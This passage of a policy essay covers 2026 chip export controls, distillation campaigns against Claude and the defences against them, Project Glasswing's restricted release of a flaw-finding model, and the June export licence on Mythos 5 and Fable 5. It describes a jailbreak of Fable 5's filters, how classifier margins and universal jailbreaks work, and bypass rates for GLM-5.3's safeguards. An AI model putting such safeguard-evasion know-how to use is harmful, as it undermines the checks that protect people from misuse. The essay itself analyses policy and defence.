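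R1-Zero, trained this way without human examples of reasoning, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students. The finished R1 scored 79.8 per cent, compared with 79.2 for OpenAI's o1. R1 did much worse than o1 on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, scoring 30.1 per cent to o1's 47.0.

DeepSeek published all these methods along with the weights. Chip controls may even have encouraged the work, and they cannot stop anyone from reusing it.

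### Did the controls fail?

It is easy to argue that the chip controls failed, because DeepSeek, a company in China, the country they targeted, built a near-frontier model and then gave it away. Whatever effect the controls had on China, they did not keep V3's abilities from small groups that could never buy a cluster. Chip controls on a country help keep dangerous models from terrorists only as long as developers there cannot build such models or choose not to publish them.

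However, V3 is poor evidence that chip controls are unenforceable, because Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China for a year. The model shows instead that the first rules were badly written. Morrison Foerster describes the controls as an effort to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can obtain to develop and deploy frontier AI. Officials did not set out to prevent every strong Chinese model. A company short of chips can still complete one efficient training run, but it can try fewer ideas beforehand and serve fewer customers afterwards.

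DeepSeek has acknowledged the shortage. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. In its report on V3.2, a model from December 2025, DeepSeek said the model had narrower knowledge of the world than leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. Liang had an obvious interest in ending the embargo. The admission about V3.2 is more persuasive, because it concerns a specific weakness that outsiders can test and that might put off customers.

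Chinese developers were still some months behind the American leaders in late 2026. Export controls could explain the gap, but so could the American companies having more money and an earlier start. Nobody can observe how far behind DeepSeek would be with unlimited access to Nvidia's best chips. How hard Chinese companies work to get restricted chips is a better sign of how much they need them than the gap is.

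### Smuggled, rented and home-made chips

That effort seems to have been large. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip industry, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If an H100 draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, that is about a million chips, or 500 times the number in the cluster that trained V3. The true number may be lower because newer chips draw more power, but they are also more capable.

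By comparison, the smuggling network that the US Justice Department broke up in 2025 handled at least $160 million worth of chips, or about 5,000 at $30,000 each. If SemiAnalysis is roughly right, that was one in every 200 restricted chips. A leak of this size badly weakens the claim that chips are easy to control, although Chinese companies would presumably have bought far more if they could have ordered them openly.

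CyberScoop cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and the company Megaspeed, and says some of the chips may have been diverted to China. The allegations remain unproven. *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in November 2026 lawmakers were examining whether American officials had mishandled an investigation into diverted chips, and that House Democrats asked for records of a related inquiry in Singapore.

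Renting chips abroad was simpler than smuggling them, because no chip had to enter China. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since the November rule. That suggests how much renting mattered and how much the rule will cost cloud and server companies. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train more of their models in China and use foreign data centres to run them.

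How tightly the new rule binds depends on the meaning of "significant" computing. BIS set the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance, which for one chip is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it counts for about 15,800 units, and

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

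The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that operate as one. V3's cluster of 2,048 H800s, each counted as roughly equal to an H100, would exceed it almost threefold. But 760 such chips, which would fall within the limit, could do all of V3's training in about five months, and DeepSeek used only 512 for R1's reasoning training. The rule is therefore a serious obstacle to a Chinese company that wants to rent enough computing power to train a frontier model in 2027, but only a minor one to a company that wants to repeat DeepSeek's 2024 work.

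A data centre can see who its customers are and how many chips they use, but it is difficult to find out who owns those customers. BIS requires sellers and data centres to investigate direct and indirect ownership, but a seller breaks the new rule only if it had "knowledge" of the forbidden use.

Chinese companies can also use domestic chips, such as Huawei's Ascend processors, the best known. Chinese factories have to make these chips without ASML's most advanced machines, because the Dutch government does not let ASML sell them to China. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Ascend chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia chips for training, while still using Ascend chips to run the model. Ordering better chips from a foreign factory is also difficult, because US rules make chip factories presume that an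 advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip, and the November rule leaves them fewer ways to rebut that presumption.

In the long run, the controls may strengthen the Chinese chip industry by guaranteeing it customers. The 2007 export rule that Liu and colleagues studied seems to have spurred the firms it affected in a similar way. If that happens again, the United States will have delayed Chinese AI but helped create a lasting competitor to Nvidia.

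### Learning from a rival's model

A developer without enough chips can still benefit from someone else's training run through distillation, which means using a stronger model (the "teacher") to train its own (the "student"). A company that owns both models can train the student to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. A customer of a closed model normally gets only text, so it collects questions and the teacher's answers, then trains the student to predict those answers. If the teacher also writes out its reasoning, the student can learn the intermediate steps. The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts.

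AI companies routinely do this with their own models to produce cheaper versions. DeepSeek, for instance, collected about 800,000 training examples, mostly reasoning written by its own models, and used them to give much smaller models strong reasoning skills. The examples average 5,355 tokens, about 4.3 billion in all. By the rule of thumb for training compute, a model of V3's size could go through the whole set once for

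6 × (37 × 10^9) × (4.3 × 10^9) ≈ 9.5 × 10^20 FLOP

This is about 0.03 per cent of what V3's main run took. The student must already be a good model, but the extra step needs very few chips.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic complained that Chinese companies were copying their models in this way, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. OpenAI's complaint came shortly before Anthropic's, according to Engadget's *Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI labs of abusing Claude*. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that three companies had held over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for just over 150,000. Anthropic does not sell access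 to Claude in China, and it said that the companies had gone through resellers. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax switch nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

The numbers then grew quickly. Anthropic accused people connected with Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, through more than 25,000 accounts. In September, according to ThePrint, it attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, peaking at nearly 3 million a day from over 3,500 accounts. The two periods overlap, so the totals may include some of the same traffic. Anthropic also alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their own customers' live conversations, some with sensitive information, through Claude and kept the replies as training data. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September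 2026* (2026) describes only one case of misuse involving the company's most capable model lines, Fable and Mythos, and that case was distillation.

The NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA went further that month in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns (2026), naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and judged that the Chinese government probably knew of it. China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

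Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported export controls. Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through network addresses and account data, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors. This is good evidence of who sent the requests, but much weaker evidence of what the companies gained from the answers.

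### Fewer tokens for distillers

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported in October that, on early evidence, new safeguards had cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 per cent. The safeguards mainly protect the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers. Xu Chao (许超, 2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, explains that full reasoning is more useful than summaries for training a student model. Anthropic trained student models on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The student trained on full reasoning solved 80.4 per cent, compared with 71.8 per cent for the one trained on summaries.

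Anthropic now restricts which accounts and models can reuse the reasoning from earlier exchanges. Classifiers, programs that sort requests, block attempts to extract this reasoning, with false alarms in fewer than one case in a thousand. Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits and must pay for blocked requests. The company has also closed tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt.

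These measures burden honest customers a little, since some developers have to update their software and a few will pay for requests that Anthropic blocked by mistake. Anthropic loses more because distillers are paying customers, and it says that it gave up "meaningful" revenue on trillions of tokens by turning them away. If a competitor keeps serving them, it earns that money and the distillers still get a capable model to learn from, so Anthropic has urged other companies to adopt similar defences. According to Martindale, direct attacks may be fairly simple to stop, but it is harder to prevent companies from buying other people's conversations with a model.

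The safeguards reduce how much reasoning a rival can collect, but they don't necessarily reduce the ability of the rival's model by the same proportion. A student model trained only on summaries of the reasoning still solved nearly nine-tenths as many problems as one trained on the full reasoning. Measuring distillation's overall contribution would also require the score of the same student model trained without Claude's outputs.

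### How much does distillation explain?

Anthropic argues that the rapid progress of Chinese companies depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, and so does not prove that innovation can get around chip controls. If so, V3 and R1 do less damage to the case for restricting chips than they seem to. Anthropic also argues that chip controls limit distillation, because large-scale extraction requires advanced chips. This second argument is only partly convincing, because fine-tuning on collected answers needs little computing, as DeepSeek's 800,000 examples show. Reinforcement learning on tasks taken from a rival needs more, but all of R1's additional training took only about 5 per cent as many chip-hours as V3.

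By DeepSeek's own account, V3 could have learned from OpenAI's models. *DeepSeek-R1* states that V3's base model learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The company says it did not include these deliberately. The US agencies accuse it of organised campaigns since at least 2024 to train both V3 and R1. The two accounts only partly conflict, because DeepSeek's denial concerns the base model's early training, while the agencies emphasise reasoning, which developers mostly teach later.

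Several facts suggest that distillation was not the main reason for DeepSeek's success. Distillation cannot explain the low-precision arithmetic and careful scheduling that made V3 cheap to train. R1-Zero improved at mathematics by training with a program that checked its final answers, without copying a teacher model's reasoning. OpenAI also hid o1's full reasoning from customers who might have copied it. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February 2026 are less than a fifth of the number of examples DeepSeek collected for R1.

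The same argument does not apply to the other companies. Alibaba's alleged traffic in the summer of 2026 was about a thousand times DeepSeek's, enough to supply a large part of a model's later training. If distillation is the core of these companies' strategy, their models should fall further behind once less reasoning is available to copy, unless they find another model to distill. But the rule on renting chips took effect about five weeks after Anthropic announced its safeguards, so if the gap widens, it will be hard to tell which caused it.

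## Project Glasswing: holding a model back while software is repaired

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company offered it only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The defenders were to repair important programs before attackers had a comparable tool. The restriction also kept most outsiders from querying the model, which they would need to do to distil it. OpenAI had also hoped that people would prepare while it held back GPT-2, but it gave them no particular repairs to make. Glasswing produced a long list of repairs, part of which is public.

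### Who got access, and on what terms

Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026), named eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model, so they could search their own systems and open-source software for flaws. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the free usage ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Participants used the model through Anthropic's API or a cloud service, so they never held its weights.

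No law required any of this. Anthropic said it wanted safeguards that could block the model's most dangerous outputs before it sold models of this class widely. The flaws it reported show why it was cautious. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anyone could use the flaw to crash a machine by connecting to it. The model found another flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. It also combined several flaws in Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine. Developers had patched all of these flaws before the announcement.

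The announcement alarmed banks. According to The Star's *Anthropic Mythos access to quadruple to about 200 Glasswing partners* (2026), the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting with bank chiefs, and financial institutions pushed for access. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said the first group had included few organisations from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. New members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and the company estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Later that month a US government order suspended access to a successor, Mythos 5.

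In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a larger programme with three tiers of access, which determine the security tasks the model will help with. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards*, independent researchers and maintainers of open-source software can apply for the Defense Access tier, while organisations using the API can apply for any tier. Anthropic began by controlling who could use the model and later relied more on controlling what each user could do with it.

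### How long the head start lasted

By 23 June, eleven weeks after the launch, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was ahead of Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The head start continued because OpenAI also required organisations to register before using its most capable hacking models.

The Chinese company Z.ai ended this head start with GLM-5.3, a model it had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that the model scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5. Z.ai gave selected security partners access first and held back the weights for two weeks. It then published them under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains. The weights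 came out about twenty weeks after Glasswing began. In early June Anthropic had expected many other companies to have such models within six to twelve months, and the first open-weight one was released less than three months later.

GLM-5.3 seems to have been a close match for Mythos Preview. In a test reported by Blanco (2026) in *GLM-5.3*, the model built working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time. They work for Anthropic, which sells a competing product, but the US government's testing centre, CAISI, also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

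The ability to find flaws was already more common than the launch suggested. Axios noted in June that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos. Anthropic said that publicly available models could find large numbers of flaws but were worse at finding the subtlest ones and at turning them into attacks. The head start therefore applied mainly to those harder tasks.

### Asking only for time

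Twenty weeks would be a poor result for a policy meant to keep a capability scarce. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, proposes a more modest aim. She takes seriously the fear that AI could help terrorists attack infrastructure or release new bioweapons. But she accepts that capabilities will spread, and wants society to make the most of the adaptation buffer before they do. She calls this "a more realistic and less authoritarian strategy".

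This is the strongest moderate argument for restricting a model. It accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's premise about falling costs but avoids the escalation they fear, because a government or company can let the restriction lapse when others catch up instead of imposing a harsher one. Its supporters still have to show that defenders accomplish something in the meantime that they would not have done anyway, and that the restriction does not hinder the defenders themselves.

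*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, by Bernardi and colleagues, helps to identify what defenders could do with the time gained by holding a model back. It distinguishes measures that change what AI can do or who has it from three kinds of adaptation: avoiding harmful use, defending against it and remedying its effects. An example of harmful use is a criminal using a model to break into a hospital's computers and demand a ransom.

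- **Changing the capability:** the developer trains the model to refuse such requests or limits who can use it.
- **Avoidance:** police trace ransom payments and prosecute the gangs, so fewer people try.
- **Defence:** the software's maker fixes the flaw and the hospital installs the fix, so the attempt fails.
- **Remedy:** the hospital keeps offline backups and has an agreement with its neighbours to take emergency patients, so a successful attack does less damage.

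A simple formula shows how the three kinds of adaptation combine:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds × damage per success

Avoidance lowers the first factor, defence lowers the second, and remedy lowers the third. Halving all three factors would cut the expected harm to an eighth. Limiting access to a model can also lower the first two factors, but only temporarily.

Glasswing used its time almost entirely on one kind of defence, finding and fixing flaws. This kind of resilience depends largely on people who can check reported flaws and repair them.

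### What defenders repaired

In an update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the web's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. But Anthropic has not published how many of the ten thousand flaws its partners fixed, so outsiders cannot judge the repair work, which may be the most useful part of the programme.

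The open-source part is easier to check because Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open-source projects. The table compares the dashboard's November figures with those from May. Coopersmith (2026) copied some of the May figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
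| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Between the two dates, the number reported rose by about 21 a day and the number patched by about three. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The real backlog is smaller, because some of the many reports sent without an independent check will be false alarms. Anthropic also warns that it may miss unannounced repairs.

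VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, reached a harsher verdict using the ledger, Anthropic's list of individual findings. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 flaws marked as fixed, only 15 more than in early September. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives the rest of the count: 4,866 flaws reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 that Anthropic had withdrawn.

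Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two sets of figures. Anthropic's 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied, while VulnCheck counted only the 217 marked "fixed" in the ledger. The larger number is the better measure of repairs to open-source code. Neither number includes repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products. Mozilla alone made 271 repairs, more than the 217 marked as fixed in the ledger.

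VulnCheck also misread the sudden rise in duplicates as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. The number of duplicates therefore reflects poor sorting by Anthropic and is little evidence of whether others had found the flaws.

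Even on the generous count, most of the reported flaws still had no patch when the head start ended. In an earlier VulnCheck analysis, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) checked the ledger on 8 September, less than two weeks after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. The ledger listed 2,096 flaws as reported and 202 as fixed. If the true number of repairs was three times the number listed, as it was in November, about three-quarters of the flaws were still open.

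### Why repair is slower than discovery

A model can report thousands of possible flaws in the time it takes a person to check a few. In Anthropic's usual process, one of six outside security firms first reproduces the problem and judges how serious it is. Somebody then checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report. Next, a maintainer has to understand the flaw and change the code without breaking anything else. Users then have to install the new version, a step that Anthropic's count of patches does not cover.

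The model's findings still need checking for safety. By May, the outside firms and Anthropic had examined 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical, and had confirmed 91 per cent as real flaws but only 62 per cent as that serious. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported in October that staff and contractors had reviewed only about 6,000 of over 29,000 candidates. The new service lets maintainers, who have the least time for checking, ask for unchecked findings and check them themselves.

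Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had examined by 6 November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor ones, according to Poireault. By then curl was so overloaded with reports from all sources that it accepted low- and medium-severity ones only in public, as Cornelißen notes. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in May to slow down.

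Companies repair their own code faster than open-source maintainers do. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for business customers, they used it with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on general sale, to patch over 2,100 flaws. They had paid staff and did not have to convince an outside maintainer that a flaw was real. A serious open-source flaw took two weeks to patch on average, not counting flaws still unpatched. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that outside experts also see repair as the bottleneck.

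Money could have eased this more than it did, but Anthropic set aside up to 25 times as much for use of the model as it gave in cash to open-source groups. Partners used the model to write patches as well as to find flaws, but a volunteer still has to review each patch before accepting it.

The delay has become more dangerous as other models improve. In November Anthropic announced that from January 2027 it would publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that the old deadline was based on the assumption that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw, but others now increasingly do. Flaws already past the 90-day limit get another 30 days. The shorter deadline may push maintainers to act sooner, but if they cannot, Anthropic will publish flaws that attackers can still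 use.

### Do better tools favour attackers or defenders?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to help defenders more than attackers, and point to earlier automated bug-finding tools. Fuzzers, a common type, feed a program huge numbers of malformed inputs until something makes it crash. Attackers can run fuzzers too, but developers can run them on new code before anyone else sees it. Developers also have the full source code, and a single repair protects everyone who installs it. If AI follows the same pattern, developers will eventually remove most flaws before release, as Anthropic also hopes.

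An attacker has a different advantage, since one remaining flaw may be enough. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and an attacker's model has a 20 per cent chance of finding any given one. If the developers fix 90 of them, the chance that the attacker finds at least one of the other ten is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

If they fix 99, it drops to 0.20. The numbers are invented, but they show why half-finished repairs may do little to protect a single program. But many attacks, like the Linux one, need a combination of flaws, and each repair can break several such combinations.

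The historical argument is weakest for software that nobody updates. A patch can put those who don't install it at greater risk, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, and capable models make that quicker. In April, Chmura (2026) warned in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* that attacks using known but unpatched flaws would probably increase. Many hospitals and schools run old systems and have few staff to maintain them. An expert quoted in SecureWorld's *Alert* expects cheap attack tools to do the most harm to industrial controls, security cameras and building systems, whose owners often don't know what equipment they have and seldom patch it.

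So far, there is little public evidence of the feared wave of attacks. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two of them. Blanco reports that by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert knew of no serious attack publicly linked to the model. This counts against the most alarming predictions, but victims often cannot tell which model an attacker used, if any. VulnCheck's finding also fits opposite conclusions, since attackers may have ignored the other flaws because they were useless or because developers had fixed them in time.

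The balance probably differs by owner. A browser company that finds flaws with AI and updates its users automatically can be better off within weeks, while a water utility with twenty-year-old control equipment may need years and a new budget to fix the flaws. Separating that equipment from the internet or preparing to run it by hand would help the utility more than finding more flaws.

### Who is left out

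A company that picks the defenders also decides whose software gets repaired first. Starting with large vendors made some sense, because a repair to Windows or Linux reaches millions of organisations that never applied to join. But it did little for software that only a hospital or a town uses, and the first group left out some sectors where a successful attack could endanger lives. In June, when Glasswing had about 200 members, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

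Choosing partners also has commercial effects. The first partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, so they could use the model months before many of their competitors. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that when Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it argued that smaller security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too. Z.ai had its own product to promote, and publishing the weights gave criminals the same tool. The complaint is still fair, because a small firm without access had to wait for a vendor's help or use a weaker model.

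Open-source repairs were already waiting for people to check them, so wider access would not necessarily have sped them up. It might have helped organisations that write their own software and have staff to fix it. For them, the restriction delayed the repairs it was meant to allow. It might have been better to rank applicants by how quickly they could fix what they found, and to pay for repairs at organisations that could not.

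Anthropic suggested at the launch that an independent body, with members from government and industry, might eventually run such work. That body could set public criteria for access and hear appeals from rejected applicants. A company choosing its customers doesn't have to do either. The body would also need to start quickly. Anthropic opened its expanded three-tier programme on 6 October, more than five weeks after GLM-5.3 became available for anyone to download.

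## The June 2026 export licence on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic itself chose the members of Project Glasswing. In June 2026 the US government took over part of that choice by requiring a licence before any foreigner could use the company's two newest models. The requirement lasted 18 days. Anthropic could withdraw the models within hours but could not limit the withdrawal to the people the government was worried about.

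### From launch to shutdown in three days

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with filters meant to stop people using it for hacking or dangerous biology. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few Glasswing partners could use it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the public version came less than three months after Anthropic held back Mythos Preview. In the month before the launch, the company doubled its safeguards staff. A person close to the company told Reuters that the US government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

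Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's filters, and the government learned of it. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both Sacks's account and Anthropic's.

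At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter, quoted in a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), required a licence to export Mythos 5 and Fable 5 "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that night. Its older models stayed available.

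After two weeks of almost daily talks, Lutnick partly relented. His second letter let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June the Commerce Department ended the licence requirement for both models.

| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
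|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved organisations, including their foreign staff |
| 1 July | The public | Approved US organisations, with talks on adding others |

### What the bypass unlocked

In his letter, Lutnick said the reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Sacks said the bypass gave access to a working "cyber weapon". Anthropic described a much milder technique in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown. The company said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known.

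Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models.

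If Anthropic is right, the restriction kept little from a foreign intelligence service, which could use Kimi without dealing with an American company. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts sided with Anthropic in an open letter. But Anthropic was testing its own product. Its comparison shows that nobody needed Fable 5 for this particular exploit, but is weaker evidence of what the same technique might have produced from more difficult code. The government did not publish the evidence behind its letter, so outsiders could not compare the two accounts properly.

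The design of the filters helps explain the disagreement. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block harmful requests and, as a "safety margin", many that are probably harmless. Some jailbreaks, or ways of bypassing the filters, only unlock requests in this margin. Others unlock one specific harmful task, and a "universal" jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic says that Amazon's technique reached only the margin and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by 30 June. An official who sees a normally blocked request go through cannot tell from that alone how much else the technique would unlock.

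Anthropic has since proposed that the industry score each jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first. A shared scale would give officials a reason for acting that others could check, provided someone other than the developer did the scoring.

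### Whether a prompt is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice in which BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. Such letters take effect immediately, without public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department had regularly sent them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but had never used one to cut off every foreigner.

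The letter could apply to people inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. For example, an engineer in California who gives a Brazilian colleague the plans for a controlled device is treated as having exported them to Brazil.

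The dispute is mainly about the word "release". Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights, design or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as releasing the model's technology. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. In opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had also said that letting people abroad use software on an American server is not an export, as long as they receive no source code or technology. Companies have relied on these opinions ever since, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

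Commerce could reply that answers do reveal a model, because a rival can use them for distillation. The Harvard essay responds by comparing answers to machine-readable object code, which the deemed-export rule exempts even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The comparison fits the rules better than it describes the danger, because reconstructing source code is slow and laborious, whereas distillation can be quick and cheap. Still, distillation requires a large volume of queries, so it is a poor reason to cut off a Canadian who asks ten questions a day.

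Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, discusses a narrower theory that applies export rules to a model's answers. The rules define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, which might include attack code written by a model. The user clearly receives the answer, so Commerce would not have to stretch the meaning of "release". But this theory covers only dangerous answers, and the letter restricted the models themselves. To justify blocking every answer, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous ones, and the two sides disagreed about that.

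The powers that Lutnick cited also fitted the order badly. One covers military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but he required licences for Britons and Canadians too. The other, from a 2018 law, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before. Mayer Brown accepts that the fear of foreign intelligence services had some factual basis, but finds no precedent for basing a worldwide licence requirement on it.

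If Commerce's reading prevailed, it would affect much more than chatbots. Any American company that sells software over the internet has foreign users, and a security firm whose product finds flaws in code could be the next to receive a letter. In *Bernstein*, one of the encryption disputes, the appeals court objected that officials could refuse a licence on vague national-security grounds with no firm deadline. Lutnick's letter similarly applied "until further notice", and Rozenshtein calls it "standardless".

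### The abandoned control on weights

A rule on model weights would have avoided most of this argument, because even lawyers who doubt that a prompt is an export accept that transferring the weights probably is one.

The Biden administration issued such a rule in January 2025, days before it left office. The AI Diffusion Rule, best known for licensing chip exports worldwide, also required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, according to GAO, the congressional watchdog. Companies were due to comply from 15 May, but that month Jeffrey Kessler, the new head of BIS, told his enforcement staff to ignore the rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The Commerce Department said that the rule "would have stifled American innovation". In June 2026, the department imposed a broader restriction on a single company by private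 letter.

The two measures guard against different dangers. A control on weights can stop a company from sending a copy of its model to a foreign partner or data centre, where the American government might not be able to recall it. Such a control would not have prevented a jailbreak, and Fable 5's customers would not have noticed the control. The June letter cut off those customers, but it would not have stopped somebody who already had a copy of the model from using it.

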